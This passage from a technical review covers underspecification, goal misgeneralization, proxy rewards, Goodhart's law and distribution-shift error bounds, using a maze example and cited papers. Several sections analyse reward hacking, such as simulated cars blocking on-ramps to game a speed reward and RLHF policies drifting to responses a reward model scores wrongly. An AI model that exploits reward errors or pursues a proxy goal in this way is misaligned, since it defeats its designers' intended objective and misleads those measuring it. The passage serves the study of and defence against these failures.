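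For neural networks, the researchers retrained the same model several times, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed. They checked that the copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data and then gave them stress tests, such as images from a different source. They also checked whether stress-test results correlated with the small differences in ordinary accuracy, which would have meant that the copies were not similar enough in accuracy to be treated as equals. Fifty image classifiers trained this way had a mean accuracy of 75.9%, with a spread of only 0.11 points. The researchers report evidence of underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging and language processing.

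One of their clearest results comes from genetics, where they varied the input features instead of the seed. Many genetic variants occur together, so a model can use any one of a cluster as a stand-in for the rest. They built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from data on a mostly British population, each using a different set of stand-ins. All 1,000 performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance on people from other backgrounds varied far more. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on British data would hardly have helped to find one that worked well for other people.

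Later work suggests that changing only the seed can miss much of the variation. Frohnapfel and colleagues made artificial data in which half the points had labels that were effectively coin flips, so good models should have split evenly on them. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 points, with varied settings and seeds, but the trees still made similar predictions on the coin-flip points. Two hundred trees, each trained on its own random resample of 800 points, came much closer to the true level of disagreement.

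The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in a network's weights, also influences which member of the set training finds. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, trained four kinds of network with three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon) to forecast how much share prices would fluctuate the next day. They measured the distance between two models $f$ and $g$ by their predictions on the same 564,795 test cases:

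$$D(f,g)=\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2\Big]^{1/2}$$

To remove the effect of chance, they started the optimizers from identical weights and gave them the data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons (all but Adam against Muon on the Transformer), the resulting models were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than repeated runs of either optimizer. Their predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

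This is good evidence that a developer can change what a network learns without changing the data or noticeably changing the score. But each optimizer had its own tuned learning rate and weight decay, so the comparison is between whole configurations rather than update rules alone. Share prices are also very noisy, and no model in the study forecast them well, which left a lot of room for equally good models to differ.

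### Policies with identical behaviour

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which make one prediction at a time. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) extends it to policies. The paper uses a stricter definition of a Rashomon set, in which the policies must behave identically in the training task but differ internally.

In their task, a simulated taxi has to complete five jobs before its fuel runs out. Each job involves picking up a passenger and driving to a destination. A program called Storm computed an optimal policy. The researchers recorded the policy's action in every state and trained 100 neural networks to copy those actions, changing only the random seed.

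The researchers compared the copies using a tool called COOL-MC, because new passengers appear at random places and watching the copies drive could not prove that any two behaved identically. COOL-MC starts from the initial state, computes the network's action, and follows every state that could result. It repeats this until it has covered every state the policy can reach, which produces a Markov chain with the exact probability of every transition. If two policies have the same chain, no number of test runs in that environment can distinguish them. Of the 100 networks, 82 had the same chain and always completed five jobs. The other 18 fell into nine further groups, and each group sometimes or always failed.

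To look for internal differences, the researchers ranked the ten inputs by how strongly a small change in each affected a network's output. The differences they show are modest. For example, fuel ranked second and the taxi's horizontal position third in some networks, while the order was reversed in others. The researchers then selected five networks with different rankings and increased the number of jobs. The table gives the probability of completing all the jobs.

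| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any member's action, best case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At seven jobs, policies that had been exactly equivalent ranged from certain success to certain failure. A majority vote did better than the average policy at six and seven jobs but failed completely at eight. The last row shows the result of choosing, in each state, the best action that at least one of the five policies would take. Storm can find these actions because it has an exact model of the new task, which a developer facing an unexpected situation would not have.

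The experiment shows that policies that agree perfectly in training can disagree elsewhere. It doesn't show that differences in input rankings caused the disagreement, because Gross and colleagues report no comparison with networks that shared a ranking. They also tested only one set of five policies in one environment.

### Disagreement without a different goal

Gross and colleagues report whether each policy finished its jobs, but not what it did when it failed. The taxis' failures could therefore be losses of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

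Policies can also disagree often while pursuing the same goal. Suppose the cheese is five squares to the right of the mouse and five squares down, with no walls between them. One mouse goes right until it reaches the cheese's column and then down, while another goes down until it reaches the cheese's row and then right. In the 6-by-6 block of squares between start and cheese, they choose different moves on 25 of the 35 squares that don't contain the cheese. Both still reach the cheese in ten steps. If discrepancy were measured on their moves, it would be 71%, even though neither mouse ever makes a mistake. The limit that Marx and colleagues proved does not apply to this example, because it assumes that each case has only one right answer.

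By contrast, the cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker have different goals but make the same moves in 99% of training mazes if they break ties between equally short routes in the same way. Counting conflicting actions would therefore rank the two cheese-seekers as further apart than the cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker. Comparing regret is more informative because each cheese-seeker has zero regret under the other's goal in every maze, while the corner-seeker has high regret under the cheese-seeker's goal when the cheese moves.

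Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. A developer can train several policies, run them in a new maze and see whether they go to different places, without first knowing which place is right. Agreement is harder to interpret because several models may agree and all be wrong, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) note in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. If a training method's inductive bias favours corners strongly enough, every retrained mouse will run to the corner, and the measured conflict between them will be zero.

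## Proxy goals that fail only in rare situations

A mouse that always runs to the corner can score almost perfectly in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem relating its small training loss to the much larger loss that can follow in deployment.

### Distinguishing levels

One model has an intended goal $R$, a proxy goal $\tilde R$ and a finite set of levels. The levels are sorted by how much pursuing the proxy can lower performance on the intended goal.

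- **Non-distinguishing level.** Every policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ in this level is also optimal for $R$.
- **$C$-distinguishing level.** Some policy that is optimal for $\tilde R$ in this level earns a return under $R$ that is more than $C$ below the best possible.

With $\gamma=0.99$, reaching cheese ten steps away gives a discounted return of 0.914. If the cheese is away from the corner, a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there loses all of that return, so the maze is 0.8-distinguishing. Cheese forty steps away gives a return of only 0.676, so no policy can lose 0.8 in that maze, and the maze belongs to neither class when $C=0.8$. If $C=0$, every level belongs to exactly one class.

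The second definition uses the word "some" because policies that do equally well under the proxy goal can do differently under the intended goal. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the maze, the proxy goal rewards only the first arrival in the corner, so a mouse that touches the corner and then fetches the cheese scores as well under that goal as one that stays there. If the corner is six steps from the start and the cheese is ten steps from both, the detour lowers the mouse's return under the intended goal by only about 0.05. The full name of the class is therefore "possibly proxy $C$-distinguishing".

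In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, $C$-distinguishing levels have probability $\alpha$ in training and a higher probability $\beta$ in deployment. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1.

### Theorem 1

The theorem assumes that returns always lie between 0 and 1, and that training can output any policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can output a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but whose return under the intended goal there is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible.

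The proof builds such a policy and then adds up its losses.

1. In each $C$-distinguishing level, let the policy behave in a way that is optimal for the proxy and loses more than $C$ under the intended goal. The definition guarantees that such behaviour exists. In every other level, let it behave in any way that is optimal for the proxy. The policy can combine these behaviours because it observes which level it is in.
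2. In training, the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels. It loses at most 1 in the others, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.
3. In deployment, it again loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, but it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels. Its average loss is therefore more than $\beta C$.

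Suppose that $\alpha=0.01$, $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.8$. In training, the policy loses more than $\alpha C=0.008$ but at most 0.01, which is half the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. To notice the training loss from the average score, a designer would have to know the best achievable average to within 0.01.

The condition $\alpha\le\varepsilon$ is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that 10% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is still 0.02. A policy that pursued the proxy in all of them could lose too much to pass. But if those levels come in ten kinds, each making up 1% of training levels, a policy can pursue the proxy in two kinds and the intended goal in the other eight and still pass. It will do badly if deployment consists mostly of those two kinds. Raising the overall share of distinguishing levels therefore doesn't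 protect against failures in kinds that remain rare.

### What the theorem leaves open

Like Lemma 1, the theorem shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible, because it doesn't model inductive bias. Many other policies fit within the same tolerance, including one that seeks the cheese everywhere and one that seeks it in the corner but freezes when it is anywhere else. The freezing mouse also loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment, so these bounds give no reason to expect a competent corner-seeker instead. That expectation has to come from evidence about how networks learn, such as the experiments in which ordinary training produced corner-seekers until about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing.

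The theorem does add precision, because it gives the shortfall a definite size, $\beta C$. Langosco and colleagues never formally defined how low a reward must be to count as goal misgeneralization, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

The theorem also assumes that the reward favours the intended goal in the rare levels as well as the common ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

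### When the reward is wrong

An incorrect reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization, but part of the mathematics is the same. The return of a policy can be written as a weighted average of rewards. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, which researchers call its occupancy measure. On a scale where these shares add up to 1, the return is

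$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

If a designer trains on $\tilde R$ when the true reward is $R$, the error in a policy's score is the average of $\tilde R-R$ with the same weights. An error in a state that the policy rarely visits barely affects this average, just as a large loss in rare levels barely affects the training average in Theorem 1. Both losses grow when the rare cases become common. In Theorem 1, this happens because the developer puts the policy into a new mix of levels. With a wrong reward, it can happen even if the levels stay the same, because optimization itself leads the policy to the states where the reward is wrong.

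A reward model, a network trained to predict the reward, can be very accurate on its data and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose that 99.9% of the recorded actions are ordinary ones with a true reward of 0.9, which the model predicts exactly. The other 0.1% are all the same odd action, which has a true reward of 0 but a predicted reward of 1. The model's average error is only 0.001, but a policy that maximizes the predicted reward always takes the odd action and has a regret of 0.9.

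A small enough average error rules this out. If every action has a probability of at least $p$ in the data and the average absolute error is $e$, the error for any single action is at most $e/p$. The chosen action can look too good by that amount and the best action too bad by the same amount, so the regret is at most $2e/p$. The same average error can therefore be safe with one dataset but dangerous with another that has a smaller $p$. With $p=0.001$, an average error of 0.001 guarantees nothing, while an average error of 0.00001 limits the regret to 0.02. For a system that writes text, some outputs are so improbable that no achievable average error would give a useful guarantee.

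### Staying close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a good proxy relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must have a correlation $r>0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount on states and actions it never visits. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

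In one of their tests, automated cars in a traffic simulator earned a proxy reward for the average speed of all vehicles, while the true reward was the negative of total commuting time. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let traffic already on the highway move freely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the base policy's occupancy measure, the true reward rose to −1,150. They got that result with the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would find it harder to choose the right strength.

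The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2=\sum\mu_\pi^2/\mu_{\text{base}}-1$. It is zero when the two policies visit every state-action pair equally often, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours pairs that the base policy rarely visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. If $g$ is the gain in proxy reward, and both rewards are in units of their standard deviation under the base policy, then

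$$\text{gain in true reward}\ \ge\ r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

If the correlation is 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward with a divergence of 2 must gain at least 0.2 standard deviations of true reward. If further training doubles the proxy gain but raises the divergence to 20, the true reward could be 0.8 standard deviations below the base policy's. The bound holds only if the new policy stays within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits. Outside them, as Liu and colleagues note, nothing limits how bad the true reward could be.

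The same divergence can also measure the shift in Theorem 1. Raising the share of distinguishing levels from 1% to 90%, without changing the mix of levels within each class, gives a divergence of about 80. A guarantee that depends on the new distribution resembling the training distribution would be of little use after such a change.

### Attributes missing from the reward

A proxy can also fail because it leaves out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with $L$ attributes that a person values, where limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot receives a reward that depends on only some of the attributes and optimizes it without limit.

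Their example is a content recommendation system. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, none can fall below zero, and the system raises the rewarded pair equally.

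| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide until all four amounts are equal. After that, every gain in proxy reward lowers the true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles at a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

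Reaching the minimum isn't always a disaster, so their main theorem gives the conditions under which utility falls below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be closed and bounded. Loosely, the second condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. This is typically because of diminishing returns. If each extra unit of revenue always reduced well-being by exactly one unit and always made up for the loss, the set would be unbounded and the trade would do no harm however long it continued.

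Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect that pursuing a proxy will often lower the true return enough to make a level $C$-distinguishing. That is plausible, but the cited theorem concerns rewards that omit attributes and allows unlimited losses, whereas returns in Theorem 1 never fall below zero.

### The geometry of over-optimization

In the table, the true objective improves and then declines as optimization continues. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman et al., 2024) explains how this happens in Markov decision processes. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point in a space with one dimension for every state-action pair. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each reward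 function corresponds to a direction across it. Optimization moves the policy's point as far as possible in the proxy's direction.

A two-dimensional example shows how pursuing a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. Let the proxy reward be a point's height, and let the true reward be its height plus its distance to the right of the origin, so that the directions in which the two rewards increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. The point starts at the origin and rises straight up by one unit, which raises both rewards to 1. It then meets a sloping edge and can climb further only by moving two units to the left for each unit of height. Climbing one more unit raises the proxy reward to 2 but lowers the true reward to 0.

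At each new edge, the path turns away from the proxy's direction, and the true reward may start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\phi$. Training should stop before the step from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ if

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1},\tilde R)-J(\pi_i,\tilde R)}{\lVert\mu_{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu_{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\phi)\,\lVert\tilde R\rVert$$

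where $\lVert\tilde R\rVert$ counts only the part of the reward that lies in directions in which policies can differ. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. When it drops below the threshold, the path has turned so far that some reward within the angle $\phi$ of the proxy would fall. In the example, the gain along the edge is $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$ per unit of distance, and $\sin45^\circ\approx0.71$, so the rule stops training at the edge. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees would use a threshold of 0.34 and carry on.

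Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without it, the true reward eventually dropped in 19.3% of experiments. This percentage depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often practical systems fail. The rule prevented every drop, but stopped so early that it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

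It would be better to choose a proxy that needs no stopping rule. Skalse and colleagues called a pair of rewards hackable if the proxy ever ranks one policy above another that is strictly better under the true reward. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recounts, they proved that when the available policies include an open region of policy space, the only non-trivial unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because, if two rewards point in even slightly different directions, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other. When there are only finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies generally exist. Hackability is also a very weak criticism of a proxy, since one bad comparison is enough to establish it, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that it does not show whether the policy that training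 produces will be harmful.

The size of the rare errors also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats a proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of the goal, the highest proxy scores are mostly due to the discrepancy. In one case the paper analyses, the expected value of the goal falls to zero as selection for the proxy becomes stricter.

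### Whether training finds the rare cases

A perfect optimizer will exploit an error in the reward however rare it is, but an actual learner improves gradually from a starting point. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient, the standard family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. They compare training on the true reward with training on a proxy that differs from it by at most $\Delta$, and only on a set of outputs with initial probability $p_0$. Up to training time $T$, the two resulting policies differ by at most $\delta$ in the probability they give to any set of outputs, provided that

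$$p_0\le\frac{2\delta}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector that describes an output. With $B=\Delta=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the wrongly rewarded outputs must have an initial probability below about one in a million when $T=1$, and below about four in a hundred billion when $T=2$. The guarantee thus weakens very quickly as training goes on. It also assumes a simple kind of policy, a single prompt and exact gradients.

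Rarity can therefore help when the reward is wrong only for outputs that a model almost never produces, because a short training run may end before the model learns to exploit the error. It can do harm when the reward is right but few levels distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, because the learner rarely encounters the levels that would correct its goal.

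## Error bounds when the distribution changes

A designer who has measured how often a policy fails in training may want to know how often it could fail in deployment. Learning theorists study this as domain adaptation, which means learning in one domain and performing well in another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from one group's email and must then work for a new user. The paper proves a three-term bound on the error in the new domain.

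### The bound term by term

A domain is a distribution over cases together with a rule that gives the correct label for each case. Let $S$ be the training domain (the source) and $T$ the deployment domain (the target). The error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the probability that hypothesis $h$ mislabels a case from $S$, and $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ is the probability that $h$ and $h'$ label it differently. For every hypothesis $h$ in a class $H$,

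$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

The first term is the training error. The middle term is half the divergence between the two domains:

$$\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\varepsilon_S(h,h')-\varepsilon_T(h,h')\big|$$

This is the largest change between training and deployment in how often any two hypotheses in the class disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the training and deployment errors of $h^*$, the hypothesis that minimizes that sum.

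The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in deployment exceeds their rate in training by at most the middle term. In training, they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these probabilities gives the bound.

Ben-David and colleagues state the theorem for yes-or-no labels, but the same argument works for any labels, so the label of a maze can be the square where the mouse should end up. Suppose the class contains only the cheese-seeker and the corner-seeker, and the cheese is always in the corner in training and never there in deployment. Both mice have a training error of 0. They never disagree in training and always disagree in deployment, so the middle term is 1. The cheese-seeker is right everywhere, so $\lambda=0$. The bound is $0+1+0=1$, which guarantees nothing, even though the learner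 may already have found the perfect hypothesis.

The divergence ignores differences that affect no hypothesis in the class. If deployment mazes had brown walls instead of grey ones but were otherwise the same, no maze would appear in both sets, yet the divergence would be 0. Adding a third mouse that stops when it sees brown walls would raise the middle term to 1. The guarantee therefore depends on the list of candidates, as the version space does.

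Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate the divergence without labels from deployment. The designer trains a classifier to tell training cases from deployment cases, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. This led engineers to train networks whose internal representations make the domains hard to tell apart. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, making the domains look similar cannot create labels where there is no information. A representation that leaves out the position of the cheese would reduce the divergence between the mazes to 0. No mouse using it could do well in both domains, and the three terms for a corner-seeker would be 0, 0 and 1. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) criticizes this use of the theory because the theorem holds only for a fixed representation and does not count the information a new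 one discards.

### Density ratios

Another bound is more useful when the deployment mazes do occur in training, but rarely. If the correct label for each maze stays the same, the deployment error is the training error with each maze reweighted by how much more probable it has become. Replacing every weight by the largest gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\Big(\max_x\frac{T(x)}{S(x)}\Big)\,\varepsilon_S(h)$$

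where the maximum is over the mazes that occur in deployment. Suppose that the share of distinguishing mazes rises from 1% to 90%, without any change in the mix within each class. The ratio is 90 for those mazes and about 0.1 for the others. A training error of 0.01 then permits a deployment error of 0.9, which is what the corner-seeker has. To guarantee a deployment error of at most 0.05, the training error must be at most about 0.00056. This is the same arithmetic that makes the deployment loss so large in Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

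The middle term of the three-term bound is 0.89 in this example, so the bound stays above 0.89 however small the mouse's training error is.

To show with 95% confidence that the training error is below 0.00056, a designer also needs about 5,400 random training mazes without a failure. If the designer could draw mazes from the deployment distribution, 59 without a failure would be enough to show with the same confidence that the error there is below 0.05.

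Outside the training support the ratio is infinite. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, note that this happens even when a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 moves to the interval from 1 to 2. But an infinite maximum isn't always a problem. In an example from *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), the training density is $e^{-x}$ and the deployment density is $xe^{-x}$ for positive $x$. The ratio is $x$, which has no maximum, but large values of $x$ are rare. A bound that uses the root mean square of the ratio, which is only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, still works:

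$$\mathbb E_T[e(x)]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_S\Big[\Big(\tfrac{T(x)}{S(x)}\Big)^2\Big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_S[e(x)^2]}$$

Here $e(x)$ is the error on case $x$.

### The impossibility theorems

These bounds might be weak only because they cover learners that ignore the deployment domain. A cleverer learner could study deployment mazes before choosing a policy. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, ask what such a learner could guarantee. It receives any number of labelled training cases and any number of deployment cases without labels. They consider three assumptions:

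- **Covariate shift.** The correct label for a given case is the same in both domains.
- **Small divergence.** The frequency with which any two hypotheses in the class disagree hardly changes.
- **A good joint hypothesis.** Some hypothesis in the class has a low error in both domains, so $\lambda$ is small.

The second and third assumptions together are sufficient, by the three-term bound. The theorems show that neither is sufficient without the other, even when covariate shift is also assumed. If either is dropped, then for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule meets the remaining assumptions but gives the learner a deployment error of at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/2.

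The maze shows why a good joint hypothesis is not enough. One designer wants the mouse to reach the cheese, and another wants it to reach the corner. With the cheese always in the corner during training, they give identical rewards. The learner may see a million deployment mazes, but not their rewards. Each designer's rule stays the same in both domains, and for each designer the class contains a perfect mouse. But if the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, a mouse can't end up at both, so its error rates under the two designers add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2.

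Ben-David and colleagues illustrate small divergence with points on a line. Each hypothesis labels points "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it. Suppose the training cases are 1,000 odd-numbered points, all labelled "no", and the deployment cases are the 1,000 even-numbered points between them. Any two thresholds disagree only on the interval between them, which contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so the middle term is only 0.001. But if the even points are all "yes", every threshold has a combined error of about 1, and the learner could not detect this from its data.

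The same paper shows that giving more weight to the training cases that resemble deployment can increase the deployment error. Suppose the training cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" above 0.9, and all deployment cases lie above 0.9. Ordinary training sets the threshold for answering "no" at 0.7, so the learner answers "no" to every deployment case. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1, which changes all these answers to "yes". This reduces the deployment error from 1 to 0 if the labels above 0.9 are still "yes", but raises it from 0 to 1 if they have changed to "no". The learner has the same data either way. Assuming covariate shift would rule out the change in labels, but a designer can't check that assumption without some labels from deployment.

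Requiring the two domains to overlap helps only to a limited extent. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, by Ben-David and Urner, reports that the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related. The paper also describes settings in which most of those samples can be unlabelled deployment cases, which are often cheaper to collect.

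The theorems, like Lemma 1 of Friedl and colleagues, show that failure is possible, not that it is likely. A learner with an inductive bias towards cheese would always satisfy the first designer and never the second.

### Finer measures of the shift

The three-term bound adds the same amount to every hypothesis, however good it is. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, instead ask how fast the deployment error falls as the training error falls. If the class contains a hypothesis that is perfect in both domains, a number $\rho>0$ is a transfer exponent when, for some constant $C$ and every $h$ in the class,

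$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\big(C\,\varepsilon_S(h)\big)^{1/\rho}$$

Suppose training cases are uniform from 0 to 2, deployment cases are uniform from 0 to 1, and the correct threshold is 0.5. The thresholds 0 and 1 disagree on every deployment case but on only half the training cases, so the three-term bound never falls below 0.5. But any threshold's deployment error is at most twice its training error, which gives $\rho=1$ and $C=2$.

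The exponent is larger when training cases are scarce where the hypotheses differ. With $\rho=2$ and $C=1$, a training error of 0.0001 means the deployment error can be as high as 0.01. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no learner can improve on the rate implied by the exponent. With $\rho=2$ and no label noise, 10,000 training examples are about as useful as 100 deployment examples, ignoring constants. The exponent is also asymmetric, because transfer from the second domain to the first can be easy when the reverse is hard.

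In the maze, a rise from 1% to 90% gives $\rho=1$ and $C=90$. If the cheese is always in the corner in training, no exponent exists, because the corner-seeker has a training error of 0 and a deployment error of 1. An exponent can exist only if every hypothesis that is perfect in training is also perfect in deployment. The domains need not overlap. For example, a rule that depends only on a point's direction from the origin makes the same errors on a small sphere as on a large one, although the spheres share no points.

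Kalavasis and colleagues prove a related result for low-degree polynomials of continuous variables, which are so constrained that a small error on one region limits the error on another. The result fails for binary features. If a feature $x_1$ is always $-1$ in training, the function $x_1+1$ equals zero throughout training but equals 2 when the feature is $+1$. The position of the cheese is such a feature when it never varies in training.

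Other recent work tightens the older bounds. Their divergence term allows for the worst pair of hypotheses, even if neither is the trained model. Suppose the trained model differs from one rival on 30% of deployment cases and from another on a separate 30%, while all three agree in training. The two rivals differ on 60%, so the divergence term is 0.6. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) proposed counting only disagreements with the trained model, which would give 0.3. *ODD* (2025) refines their estimate by accounting for where the two domains overlap. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) gives tighter bounds for training on several domains at once, but its guarantee requires both the number of domains and the number of samples in each to grow.

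### Coverage in sequential tasks

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded behaviour without trying anything new, has its own version of the density ratio. The concentrability coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C_\pi=\max_{t,s,a}\frac{\mu^\pi_t(s,a)}{\mu^{\text{data}}_t(s,a)}$$

where $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$. The recorded data cover the policy if this coefficient is finite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues that the number of samples sufficient to come close to the best policy grows in proportion to that policy's coefficient. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data.

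Covering single actions is much easier than covering whole routes. Suppose a task has ten steps with four actions at each, and every action leads to the same next state but only one earns a reward. Random behaviour takes the right action a quarter of the time at each step, so the coefficient is 4. The same ratio for the complete sequence of right actions is $4^{10}$, or about a million. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that the difference can be exponential.

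Covering every possible policy is a much stronger requirement than covering the best one. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, points out that covering every policy would take an enormous amount of data in a game such as Go, where some policy can reach almost any position. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that pessimistic algorithms, which assume the worst about actions with few records, often need coverage of only the best policy. But Che also lists a setting in which no algorithm can solve every task with a reasonable amount of data, even though the data cover every policy and a linear formula can represent each policy's value. These tasks become solvable if the data consist of complete trajectories instead of separate steps.

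The state can include the maze. Suppose that 1% of the recorded runs are in distinguishing mazes, and that the recorded mouse took the right route in a tenth of those. If such mazes make up 90% of deployment, the coefficient of the cheese-seeker could be as high as $0.9/0.001=900$. A mouse that learns by exploring can reduce the part of the coefficient due to the choice of route, but not the part due to the mix of mazes. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes exploration as the agent creating its own coverage, whereas an offline learner inherits it.

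### Reward models and language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that score well under a reward model, which has itself learned from people's comparisons of earlier responses. As the language model changes, it produces responses unlike those on which the reward model learned. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that the resulting error in the policy's average reward is at most

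$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2(D_\theta\,\|\,D_{\text{train}})}\;\times\;\sqrt{\text{mean squared error on }D_{\text{train}}}$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution of prompts and responses used to train the reward model, and $D_\theta$ is the distribution for the new policy. If the reward model is wrong by 1 on 1% of the training cases and exact on the rest, its root mean squared error is 0.1. Suppose that optimization raises the share of the wrongly scored cases to 90%. The chi-squared divergence is then about 80, as for the same shift in mazes, so the first factor is 9 and the bound is 0.9, which is also the actual error.

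Tang and colleagues split the first factor into two parts that are multiplied together, one for new prompts and one for new responses. If each part is 3, the product is 9. The parts correspond to unfamiliar mazes and unfamiliar routes. In practice the second factor is hard to measure, because comparisons between responses do not directly reveal the true reward.

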